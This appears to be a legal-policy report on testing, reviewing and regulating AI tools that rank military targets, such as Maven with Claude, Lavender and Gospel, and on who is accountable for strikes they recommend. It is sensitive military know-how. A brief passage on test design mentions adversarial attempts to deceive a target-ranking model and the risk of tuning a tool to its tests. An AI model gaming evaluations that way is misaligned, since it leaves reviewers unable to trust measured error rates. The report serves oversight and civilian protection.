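In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that evaluation should cover the whole system, including the operators and the command structure. The ICRC's guide supports a similar approach for weapons generally, since it says that a weapon's effects result from both its design and how it is used. The most sensible thing to review is therefore a configured platform with a stated concept of use. The review would list the base model, with its exact version, as one component.

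For example, one unit might use a model to rank warships at sea, while another uses the same model to rank apartments in a city where fighters may be sleeping. Approval for the first use would be very little evidence that the second is lawful. Reviewers who examined the complete arrangement could approve the naval use and either refuse the urban one or limit it to sites that someone has observed in the past day.

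A reviewer can attach conditions to a weapon's use because Article 36 requires states to determine whether the weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". Buchan gives the hypothetical example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but badly at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it works. For Where's Daddy?, Buchan would require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, since the system is designed to find people at home.

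The review also has to cover law outside IHL, which may include the right to privacy if a model depends on mass surveillance. Lawyers disagree about how far that right applies abroad and in wartime. The European Court of Human Rights has set strict tests for mass surveillance, but they bind only some states.

### When an update makes the tool new

Buchan would require another review after a "material change", such as altering a program that defends a state's own network so that it pursues intruders into the attackers' networks, but not after a change like making a drone lighter to save fuel. Buchan rejects the view that AI systems need continuous review. The *Tallinn Manual* similarly distinguishes "significant" from "minor" changes, and Vestner and Borgesano recommend this distinction for AI, though they admit that the boundary is hard to define.

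This standard is harder to apply to a language model, because a small change to its instructions can have a large effect. Suppose a test set contains 500 sites, of which 100 are military objectives. The standing instructions tell the model to list sites with "confirmed" military use, and it lists 80 military sites and two civilian ones. Someone then changes "confirmed" to "likely", and the model lists 95 military sites and 35 civilian ones. The edit is surely material, but nobody could have measured its effect by reading it.

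A change in the tool's function or test results should therefore trigger a new legal review, regardless of how much text or code has changed. Staff would run the same tests before releasing any update and send the tool back for review if the results fell outside limits set in the first review. They would also have to add new cases over time, or engineers might tune the tool to the tests.

| Change | Is the tool "new" again? | What staff should do |
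|---|---|---|
| A user asks a different question within the approved task | No | Record it and check samples |
| New reports arrive from sources already covered | Usually not | Monitor the error rate |
| Data come from a new region or type of sensor | Possibly, because the old tests may not represent it | Test on local cases first |
| Someone rewrites the standing instructions | If the results change materially | Run the full test set before release |
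| A new version or another supplier's model replaces the old one | Presumably, until tests show otherwise | Repeat the tests, including those with users |
| A search tool starts to rank targets | Yes, because its function has changed | Carry out a new legal review |

On this approach, replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok in Maven would call for a full set of tests, even if users saw the same screen. A tool can also become unreliable without being modified. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. If the enemy moves its command posts from barracks into office buildings, a model that learned to look for barracks may need another evaluation. Because the tool isn't strictly "new", the obligation to respond would come from the duties of precaution and constant care.

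A central committee can't carry out every review at this pace. Buchan accepts that a commander can carry out a review with a legal adviser, but doubts that people in the field will always understand complex AI or be able to reach the engineers who do. A ministry could set the tests and limits and let local lawyers and engineers approve changes that stay within them. Germany already ties its reviews of cyber tools to operational planning.

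### A workable test plan

Suppliers' own tests are a poor substitute for a weapons review. Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey write that the tests suppliers use to decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. Suppliers mostly compare their models with competitors' models, in controlled settings that reveal little about people working under pressure.

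A state could organise its own tests for a target-ranking model in five steps:

1. **Write down the use.** Officials specify the task, the kinds of target, the region, the data sources and the number of nominations that reviewers will handle in a day.
2. **Set the limits.** Before seeing any results, they decide how many mistakes of each kind they will accept. Nominating a hospital should count for more than missing a radar.
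3. **Test the software alone.** Staff run past cases whose answers they know, including outdated entries, protected sites and ambiguous reports. They keep these cases from the supplier, repeat them with different wording, and add attempts to deceive the model.
4. **Test it with users.** Analysts work at the planned pace with the real screen, while a comparison group does the same work without the model.
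5. **Decide and monitor.** The reviewer approves the tool, refuses it or attaches conditions, and the unit reports errors after deployment.

If a model makes no serious mistake in 300 independent test cases, testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. At 1,000 nominations a day, a rate just below 1% would still produce almost ten serious mistakes daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake. Copies of one case with only the street names changed would not count as independent.

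Testers could use Drinkall's Civilian Target Rate and Dual-use Target Rate for a model that drafts plans over many steps. Since the civilian strikes in those simulations came in clusters, testers should also count how many simulations contain at least one such strike.

Testers also have to measure accuracy. In a report to Congress, the Pentagon said that an AI assistant and a new layer of civilian data in Maven had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey respond that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. A reviewer would want to know how many schools and clinics the analysts found with and without the new tools.

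Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) stresses that simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how a system may fail, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing in another. It also rejects finishing the testing on the battlefield. A force can learn from errors during operations, but it needs enough evidence beforehand to justify putting civilians at risk.

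### What a supplier's closed model conceals

Companies often let customers use a model without giving them its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, or the data they trained it on. A state can still test what such a model does, but it may be unable to find out:

- whether the training data included the test cases, which would make the results look better than they should;
- which regions, languages and kinds of building the data covered poorly;
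- whether someone tampered with the model during development;
- what mistakes the supplier found in its own tests;
- whether the supplier has changed the model since the state tested it.

A state can get some of this information by contract. It can demand a fixed version, notice of every change, the supplier's test results and access for its own engineers. Goussac and Liivoja find that contractual and proprietary issues can prevent suppliers from sharing information, and observe that buying AI is often more like buying a service than buying goods. A state that buys a service may not control when the service changes. The law of armed conflict does not bind suppliers, as Sari and Evans point out, so a state has to bargain for this information.

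Even the supplier often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Buchan warns that an excellent record of telling soldiers from civilians may therefore be "more luck than judgement". For example, a model that recognises military trucks by the muddy roads they usually appear on may do well in every test and then fail in a city. Full access to the weights would let a state keep using the same version and run deeper tests, but it would not guarantee an explanation of the model's answers.

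In the United States, Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon's users knew little about the model. A reviewer would have needed to speak to both to understand the model and its concept of use.

Buchan would put the burden on technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to stable environments or defensive tasks, require direct human control, or refuse approval. Requiring a human decision adds little for a tool that only advises, because a human already makes the decision. More useful conditions would limit how many targets the model can nominate, exclude populated areas, or bar it from suggesting any site that lacks a recent photograph.

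### What precautions in each case cannot settle

An officer who checks a single target file can find out whether that building is a clinic, but not that the model leaves out one warning in 50. The file doesn't show what was omitted, so someone has to compare many of the model's answers with the original records to find the error rate. A review can do this before a war, when there is time to redesign the screen, train more analysts or choose another product.

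A weapons review can also settle who is responsible for a check. If reviewers had asked Central Command and Palantir before the Minab strike whether Maven was supposed to catch outdated intelligence, and then tested it with old entries, they would probably have exposed the two organizations' misunderstanding. Officials could then have added the function or told planners in writing to check the dates themselves.

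Critics of reviews have reason to worry that official approval will make users less careful. A planner told only that a tool has been approved as lawful might defer to it more often, as the West Point cadets did with their adviser after learning that it had been extensively tested. It would be safer to give commanders the measured error rates, the kinds of site on which the model failed and the conditions attached to its use, because they still have to decide whether a particular building is a lawful target.

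## What states say and do

Commanders will receive measured error rates only if their governments order the measurements. Most governments disclose little about how they test or review software that recommends targets, but what they disclose can carry legal weight, particularly for the United States and Israel, whose duties depend mainly on customary international law.

### Practice accepted as law, statute and policy

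A practice counts towards custom only if states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Two armies might each have a lawyer examine a new target-ranking program. The first army's orders cite the state's obligations under IHL, while the second's cite a ministry directive meant to avoid buying bad software. Even if the lawyers do identical work, only the first army's reviews are evidence of a legal duty.

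A statute is harder to drop than a directive, because officials must follow it until the legislature changes it. But it binds only the enacting state's officials, and it supports a rule of customary international law only if the legislature thought it was carrying out an international obligation. Most American rules on military AI are directives or presidential memoranda, and Congress is trying to turn some of them into statutes.

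### American rules on weapons and on software

The United States accepts feasible precautions as a legal duty but treats weapons reviews mainly as policy. The Pentagon's 2020 directive on its law-of-war programme, Directive 2311.01, requires a legal review of weapons and weapon systems that the department intends to acquire. This requirement lacks the treaty's phrase "means or method of warfare", the wording most likely to cover software that only advises.

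Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is closer to the subject. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the revised version requires commanders and operators to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

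The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank targets already selected. A missile battery that ranked incoming aircraft would meet that definition. Maven similarly ranks buildings for a planner, who passes the list to an air wing, but the directive covers weapon systems and Maven is a separate platform. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and accepts that this would require a new definition.

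On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum refers to "AI systems that respect the chain of command", a phrase broad enough to include decision support, and it keeps commanders accountable for their obligations. But its main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

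Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 told officials to use models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military uses, and to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. That makes the law the only limit on how forces use the software, so it matters a great deal who checks legality and when.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems. His question was about American troops, but software that can misidentify an allied convoy as an enemy one can also misidentify a civilian bus as a military target.

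### The rise and dismantling of the civilian-harm programme

The most detailed American policy on protecting civilians came from the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of 2022, which followed public outcry over deadly strikes in Syria and Afghanistan. A formal instruction in 2023 required quarterly public reports on civilian harm. It also required investigators to accept an allegation if harm was "more likely than not", a lower standard than near certainty. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) traces how the Pentagon adopted the plan and then abandoned much of it.

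By February 2025 the Pentagon had made progress in hiring specialists and issuing instructions to its commands. By the end of that fiscal year, the programme's staff had fallen from 40 to nine (seven civilians and two service members). Thompson and colleagues call this a cut of about two-thirds, but a fall from 40 to nine is 78%. They also report that the administration scrapped the civilian-harm database and replaced human analysts with AI assessments.

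The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives. That finding covers 2022 to 2025, so the failure began before the cuts. The inspector general also found that the department might not be complying with its 2023 instruction, a policy that federal law requires it to have.

According to an unnamed official in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the administration wants to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but needs Congress to repeal the law requiring it. That law has slowed the dismantling but not stopped it, because the centre can lose the staff who would check a target list while it still legally exists.

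David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be much use against an opponent such as China. The plan's drafters insisted that it could be scaled up. Deptula has a point about methods, since a team that spends days on one house can't do the same for 1,000 targets. But a larger campaign also creates more chances for mistakes, and the customary duty to take feasible precautions still applies in full when a government cuts its staff.

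### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to impose some limits by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's proposed safeguards in February 2026, designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI.

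The courts have split over two designations of Anthropic made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). These decisions concern the government's treatment of a supplier and do not determine what precautions a commander must take when using Claude.

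Anthropic's two limits would also have allowed the use most relevant to this report, the kind that reporters described in Iran. A planner who asks Claude to rank targets and then decides which to strike is not using an autonomous weapon, so the company could have won the entire dispute without preventing this use.

Supplier terms can still help protect civilians. They can forbid uses that the law permits, and disclosures made under them can affect how the law applies to a strike. If a supplier warns that its model omits one date in 20 from its summaries, officers who receive the warning can't reasonably rely on a summary without checking the dates. The warning makes that check an obviously feasible precaution under the officers' existing duty.

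A contract cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, and civilians cannot rely on terms that the parties can renegotiate. The state has the same legal duties whether the supplier forbids targeting, permits it or knows nothing about it.

The June memorandum further reduced suppliers' leverage. It bars a company from unilaterally withdrawing a deployed model, even over safety concerns, as The Next Web reports. It also directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Waivers last no more than a year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The government has a reasonable argument against sudden withdrawal, since losing a model during an operation might also remove a useful check on protected sites.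 But under the ban, a supplier that finds a dangerous fault depends on the Pentagon to stop using the model.

### Proposals and questions in Congress

The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill for 2027 would both address decision support. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text before it goes to the president. The final votes usually come in December or January, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

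The House provision, Section 1524, is the clearer of the two. It would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The committee's wording, which appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, expressly includes target development and the choice of weapons. The revised policy would have to cover testing, training, human responsibility and the ability to trace how a system reached its output.

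Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He argues that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because people with different expertise have to agree, whereas nobody can easily follow how an AI system arrived at its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve.

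The Senate's section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require reviews during design and before fielding, an updated legal review, and tests in realistic conditions. If it becomes law in this form, it will require by statute a legal review of some targeting software, which the Pentagon's present directives don't clearly require.

The bill's central standard, that "ultimate human responsibility" be preserved, fits advisory software badly. The bill defines this responsibility partly as the ability to stop "the use of force by the system". A language model that ranks targets uses no force, so an officer could meet that part of the definition by declining to order a strike. The rest of the definition is more useful because it requires that commanders can ensure compliance with international law and understand the operational context.

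The committee would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Senators have also introduced bills with stricter tests. Adam Schiff's bill would require trials with a realistic civilian presence. Elissa Slotkin's would let the defence secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than a trained human operator's. The Senate committee adopted the ban without the waiver, which makes the ban stronger but apparently also removes the comparison with human operators. That comparison would have been a good test for decision support too.

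Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before a force deploys an AI system. The bills also do not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs. A unit could train its operators, log every incident and keep a person in charge, yet still give that person only a few seconds to review each of 1,000 recommendations.

Members of Congress and outside experts have kept pressing for answers. At a Washington hearing on 16 September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to keep safeguards in the defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026)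 sets out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Some lawmakers proposed limiting Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon released its findings on the Minab strike.

This activity is good evidence that lawmakers see a gap in Pentagon policy, but much weaker evidence of a gap in international law, because a legislature may write an existing duty into statute to make officials comply with it.

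### What Israel has said

Israel's public statements describe the checks made after a machine suggests a target. When the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked about Gospel, the military said that a target the system selects goes through processes designed to ensure meaningful human involvement before an attack. In its accounts of Lavender, the military likewise emphasises that analysts must examine each target independently.

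If the military follows these procedures, they are precautions of the kind Article 57 describes, but it has not published enough to show whether it follows them. An expert interviewed by Responsible Statecraft urged policymakers to ask what the human review "really" looks like, because people who approve targets may only be rubber-stamping them. Publishing review times and rejection rates would help answer that question without revealing who the targets were.

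The military's statements don't establish whether Israeli lawyers reviewed Gospel or Lavender as a means of warfare before units began using them. Checks on individual targets do not replace such a review, and how regularly Israel conducts weapons reviews is disputed.

### Allies, China and Russia

Britain, the Netherlands and Australia are parties to Additional Protocol I, so all three must review new means and methods of warfare. Few governments appear to have publicly committed to reviewing stand-alone tools that only recommend targets.

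Existing state statements do not settle whether a language model that recommends targets needs a weapons review. The Netherlands reviews a targeting sensor together with its missile system because the two are connected. Australia described its review process in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which were not about advisory software. A reader could infer from either that a language model linked to a launcher needs review, but not that one on a planner's laptop does.

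Dutch and British policy on civilian harm has become more open while the American programme has shrunk. In 2026 the Dutch defence ministry offered an apology and compensation to victims of an airstrike on a university building in Mosul a decade earlier. According to Thompson and colleagues, it also plans to agree with allies on which civilian-harm topics to discuss before future coalition operations. Those discussions would be a good time to ask how an ally's software produces its target lists. A British review, which the defence ministry summarised for two civil-society groups in April 2026, recommended investing in tracking and investigating harm. All of this is policy, and it deals more with what happens after a strike than with the legal review of software.

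China is also a party to the Protocol. Its *Position Paper on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls on countries to ensure that new weapons, means and methods of warfare comply with IHL. This repeats the treaty's broad terms but leaves open whether they cover advisory software. Russia, another party, maintains that IHL already governs autonomous technologies. If so, IHL should also govern a commander who relies on a machine's advice. However, Russia made this argument to resist new rules on weapons and did not specify what the existing rules require of decision support.

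### Declarations, summits and the UN talks

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the closest states have come to a shared position on decision support. The United States drafted it, and *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) analyses its terms. The declaration's definition of AI includes "generating recommendations" and tasks that stay "purely in the digital realm", so it clearly covers a model that ranks targets.

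The declaration calls on states to use "appropriate care" with all military AI, extending a phrase that the Pentagon had already applied to autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. West interprets the phrase as requiring conscious decisions in context, by people who know how the system works and understand the target and its surroundings. The declaration also calls on states to provide training against automation bias and to make sure their own personnel can audit the data and design of their systems.

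The declaration recommends "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep the use of military AI within international law. This goes beyond Article 36 in one respect, because it covers every military AI capability, whether or not the software is a means of warfare. But the words "such as" let states choose another step, and the declaration is non-binding. By endorsing it, a state shows that it considers reviews sensible without accepting that customary law requires them.

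The summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) also deal with military AI beyond weapons. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

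In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life cycle. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC responded in 2025 with a submission that called for legal reviews of AI that affects the use of weapons.

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the forum most likely to produce a treaty, but its talks concern autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 its members failed to agree to negotiate a binding text. The 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide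 later whether it should be binding.

The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Swiss officials, who presided over the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover a model whose recommendations a person approves.

| Text or forum | Does it cover software that only advises? | Legal force |
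|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes; it expressly includes AI that generates recommendations | None |
| REAIM summits | Yes, as part of military AI generally | None |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | Yes; it seeks views on areas beyond autonomous weapons | Not binding, though votes can be evidence of what states consider law |
| UN weapons-convention talks | No, unless states widen the subject | None yet; a binding protocol remains possible |
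| ICRC submission (2025) | Yes, if the software affects the use of weapons | Influential opinion, but not state practice |

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, criticises these discussions as broadly permissive. It wants states to stop using AI to recommend targets until new rules are in place. It argues that hypothetical benefits to civilians should not outweigh the harm already seen in real conflicts. States that endorsed the Political Declaration instead accept such tools and seek to govern how people use them.

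### What the practice supports

The evidence is strongest for the duty to take precautions. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state tends to confirm a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions or justifications within that rule. Israel's response to the reports about Lavender fits this reasoning fairly well. The military denied the officers' account and pointed to its checks on each target. It did not argue that the law allows a force to rely on a list because a computer compiled it. American policy similarly keeps commanders accountable for their obligations when they use AI.

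These positions support the view that the duty still applies when the tools change. They don't establish how many minutes a reviewer needs or what evidence the screen must show, because governments have kept their statements general.

State practice gives much less support to a customary duty to review advisory software. The United States reviews weapons but denies that customary law requires it to, and the declaration that mentions legal reviews for all military AI is voluntary. Among parties to Additional Protocol I, neither the positions of China and Russia nor the known practice of American allies shows agreement that such software is a means or method of warfare. New American legislation could make reviews more common, but if Congress acts only to improve oversight, those reviews will not reflect the sense of international obligation that a customary rule requires.

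Many governments have taken no public position, and lawyers should be careful about what they infer from that. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that a failure to react can be evidence of *opinio juris* (acceptance of a practice as law) only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that doesn't know how an ally configured its targeting software has had no real opportunity to object. Silence about a published policy that denied any duty to verify machine-generated targets would be stronger evidence of acceptance.

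States seldom publish weapons reviews because a useful review describes what a system does badly. The absence of a published review of Maven's language models is therefore equally consistent with a thorough classified review that imposed strict conditions and with no review at all.

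## Who answers for an unlawful strike that software recommended

A classified weapons review may prevent a mistaken strike, but it doesn't help the survivors of one find out who was responsible. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that decision-support tools such as Lavender are creating an accountability "chasm". West considers such fears overblown, because existing law already holds commanders and states responsible. Strictly speaking, an accountability gap exists only if serious harm occurs and existing law can't hold any person or state responsible. There would therefore be no gap if no individual were guilty of a crime but the state still had to answer for the strike.

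### The state

The rules on state responsibility are customary law, so they bind the United States and Israel. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' conduct is attributable to their state even when they exceed their orders, whatever software they used. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) concludes that military AI raises no unique issues of state responsibility, though it may complicate the responsibility of individuals.

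A responsible state must end the breach and make full reparation. A state can be responsible for failing to verify a target without proof that an officer had a guilty mind, but someone must show that a feasible check was missing. West would go further for autonomous weapons, arguing that states that want their benefits must accept responsibility for indiscriminate attacks caused by unpredictable software errors, because such errors are an inherent risk of these weapons. That reasoning is harder to apply to software that only gives advice. If staff tested the software well, checked the file properly and still bombed a clinic, the state may not have breached its duty to take precautions.

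Finding a court that can hear the case is often harder than identifying the rule. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, for example in an earlier treaty. Iran sued there in 1989 over the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, relying partly on a 1955 friendship treaty that the United States has since ended. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability. American courts offer little help because the statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat in wartime.

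### Intent, recklessness and honest mistakes

Failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury, but it doesn't list a failure to verify. An officer who never opens a target file may therefore put the state in breach without committing a war crime.

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a school. An officer who wants to kill the pupils acts with purpose, and one who knows the building is a school but wants to destroy it anyway acts with knowledge. One who suspects it may be a school and accepts that risk is reckless, and one who never considers the possibility but should have is negligent.

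Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) traces the case law. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in its Galić judgment of 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", but that negligence is not enough. The ICRC takes the same view in its commentary on Article 85 of Additional Protocol I. But the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires "intent and knowledge", and the court's appeals judges rejected an attempt to read recklessness into those words. Before the ICC, an honest belief that a school was a barracks would be a defence even if unreasonable.

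The two treaties also differ on whether an attack must harm anyone. As Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains, the Protocol's crime requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute criminalizes the conduct whatever its result. An ICC prosecutor could therefore charge someone over a missile that killed nobody, but would have to prove more about that person's state of mind than under the Protocol.

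Hathaway and Khan argue that the stricter rule applies only at the ICC, which handles the gravest cases, and that recklessness remains enough under customary law. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, questions their reliance on tribunal judgments, which are only a subsidiary source of custom. The objection matters most for the United States and Israel, which have joined neither treaty. A prosecutor who relied on recklessness under international law to charge their officers would need to show that states themselves accept that standard, and tribunal judgments don't fully establish this.

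Prosecutors can bring other charges under national law. American military law punishes dereliction of duty and involuntary manslaughter, neither of which requires intent to kill civilians. But after a US gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 service members administratively and brought no criminal charges. The military found that none of them had known the building was a hospital.

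Attackers who are not lawful combatants can be convicted of murder under ordinary criminal law even if they mistook a civilian target for a military one. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder over the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, although the missile crew had probably taken the airliner for a military aircraft. Members of a state's armed forces normally have immunity from murder charges for lawful acts of war, so prosecutors could rarely bring such charges against the users of a system such as Maven.

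### Carelessness as evidence of intent

It is hard to prove what someone was thinking, so courts usually infer it from conduct. On that basis, Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute interview on the Minab school strike that the failure to verify the target was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the people responsible could hardly deny having intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Her argument has some support from the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, which advised prosecutors to consider a commander's duty to verify targets when deciding whether the commander had the necessary state of mind.

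One objection is that this turns carelessness into intent. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) argues that the killings there were reckless or negligent but not purposeful. If courts treated them as intentional, they would blur the difference between a careless crew and one that wanted to kill patients.

The same carelessness can also suggest ignorance. An officer who never opened the file didn't see the photograph of a playground, and a language model's confident summary may have removed any suspicion. Bo's earlier paper for the Asser Institute, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, acknowledges that even a standard close to recklessness would often not be met when people and machines select targets together, because the machine changes what its users perceive and understand.

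Bo's inference is strongest when someone received a warning. Suppose two officers skip the same check. One has just read that a third of the database is out of date, and the other has a report that analysts rechecked every entry last week. Skipping the check is good evidence that the first officer was reckless, but weak evidence that the second was anything worse than negligent. For Minab, a record of who saw the reported database warnings would therefore be more useful to a prosecutor than further proof that the school was easy to recognise.

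It is harder to decide what a commander knew when the target list is large. If each of 1,000 strikes has an independent 1% chance of hitting the wrong place, the chance of no mistakes is about one in 23,000. A commander who knows the error rate therefore knows that some strikes are practically certain to go wrong. Prosecutors might call that knowledge, even under the Rome Statute. The defence would answer that the commander believed each particular target to be lawful, and that any large campaign makes some mistakes almost certain. The defence has the better argument if staff took feasible precautions, since otherwise any commander who ran a large campaign would be criminally liable. Its argument is much weaker if the commander knew of an easy check that would have removed most of the mistakes and refused to use it.

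### What commanders must know

A commander who approves an unlawful strike can be liable for that decision. Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes under the separate doctrine of command responsibility. Under customary law, they are criminally responsible if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test for military commanders is close to a negligence standard.

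That lower standard applies to the commander, but only if a subordinate commits a crime. If ten analysts each make an honest mistake, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. The blog Rethinking SLIC raises the same problem for autonomous weapons, because a machine has no guilty mind and so cannot commit a crime.

Scharf and Bazzy would solve this by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" and letting courts treat developers, procurement officers and operators as their commanders. This would widen liability, but the word "subordinate" would then mean very little, because a language model cannot be court-martialled and a procurement officer who signed a contract two years ago has no command over a strike today. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to make this change by adapting existing doctrine, but the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. They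 also propose holding people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful attacks more likely. This keeps the focus on a human choice, but it would still need a threshold, because almost any increase in the number of strikes makes some unlawful attack more likely.

A commander doesn't need to understand a model's internal workings, but West says they should know, among other things, how well the system distinguishes civilian from military objects, how often its data are updated, how it weighs old information against new, and whether it errs towards caution when a target is ambiguous. A commander who can't answer these questions has poor grounds for relying on the tool. West concludes that such a commander would be liable for any resulting war crime. This conclusion assumes that a war crime has occurred, which often depends on the state of mind in dispute.

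Fault reports can provide part of the missing proof. If a commander learns that the model leaves out dates and that analysts keep approving undated files despite doubting them, the analysts may be acting recklessly and the commander has reason to know it. Where recklessness is enough for the analysts' crime, command responsibility could apply without treating the model as a subordinate.

### Suppliers and developers

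A supplier doesn't launch the strike, so the likely criminal charge is complicity. In the case of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that under customary law an accomplice must know that their help will have an effect on the crime, or be aware of a substantial likelihood that it will. The Rome Statute generally requires that an accomplice act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A comment on the ICC Forum points out that the ICC can try only natural persons, so it could charge a company's executives but not the company.

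Selling a product for use in war does not by itself make the seller criminally liable. In 1946 a British military court convicted two managers of a firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because they knew that the camp used it to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician. A software executive who knows that a model omits one date in 20 knows that it is defective, but not that anyone is using it to commit a crime. The executive's legal position would change if they learned that a unit was using the model to find and bomb refugee shelters and kept providing support.

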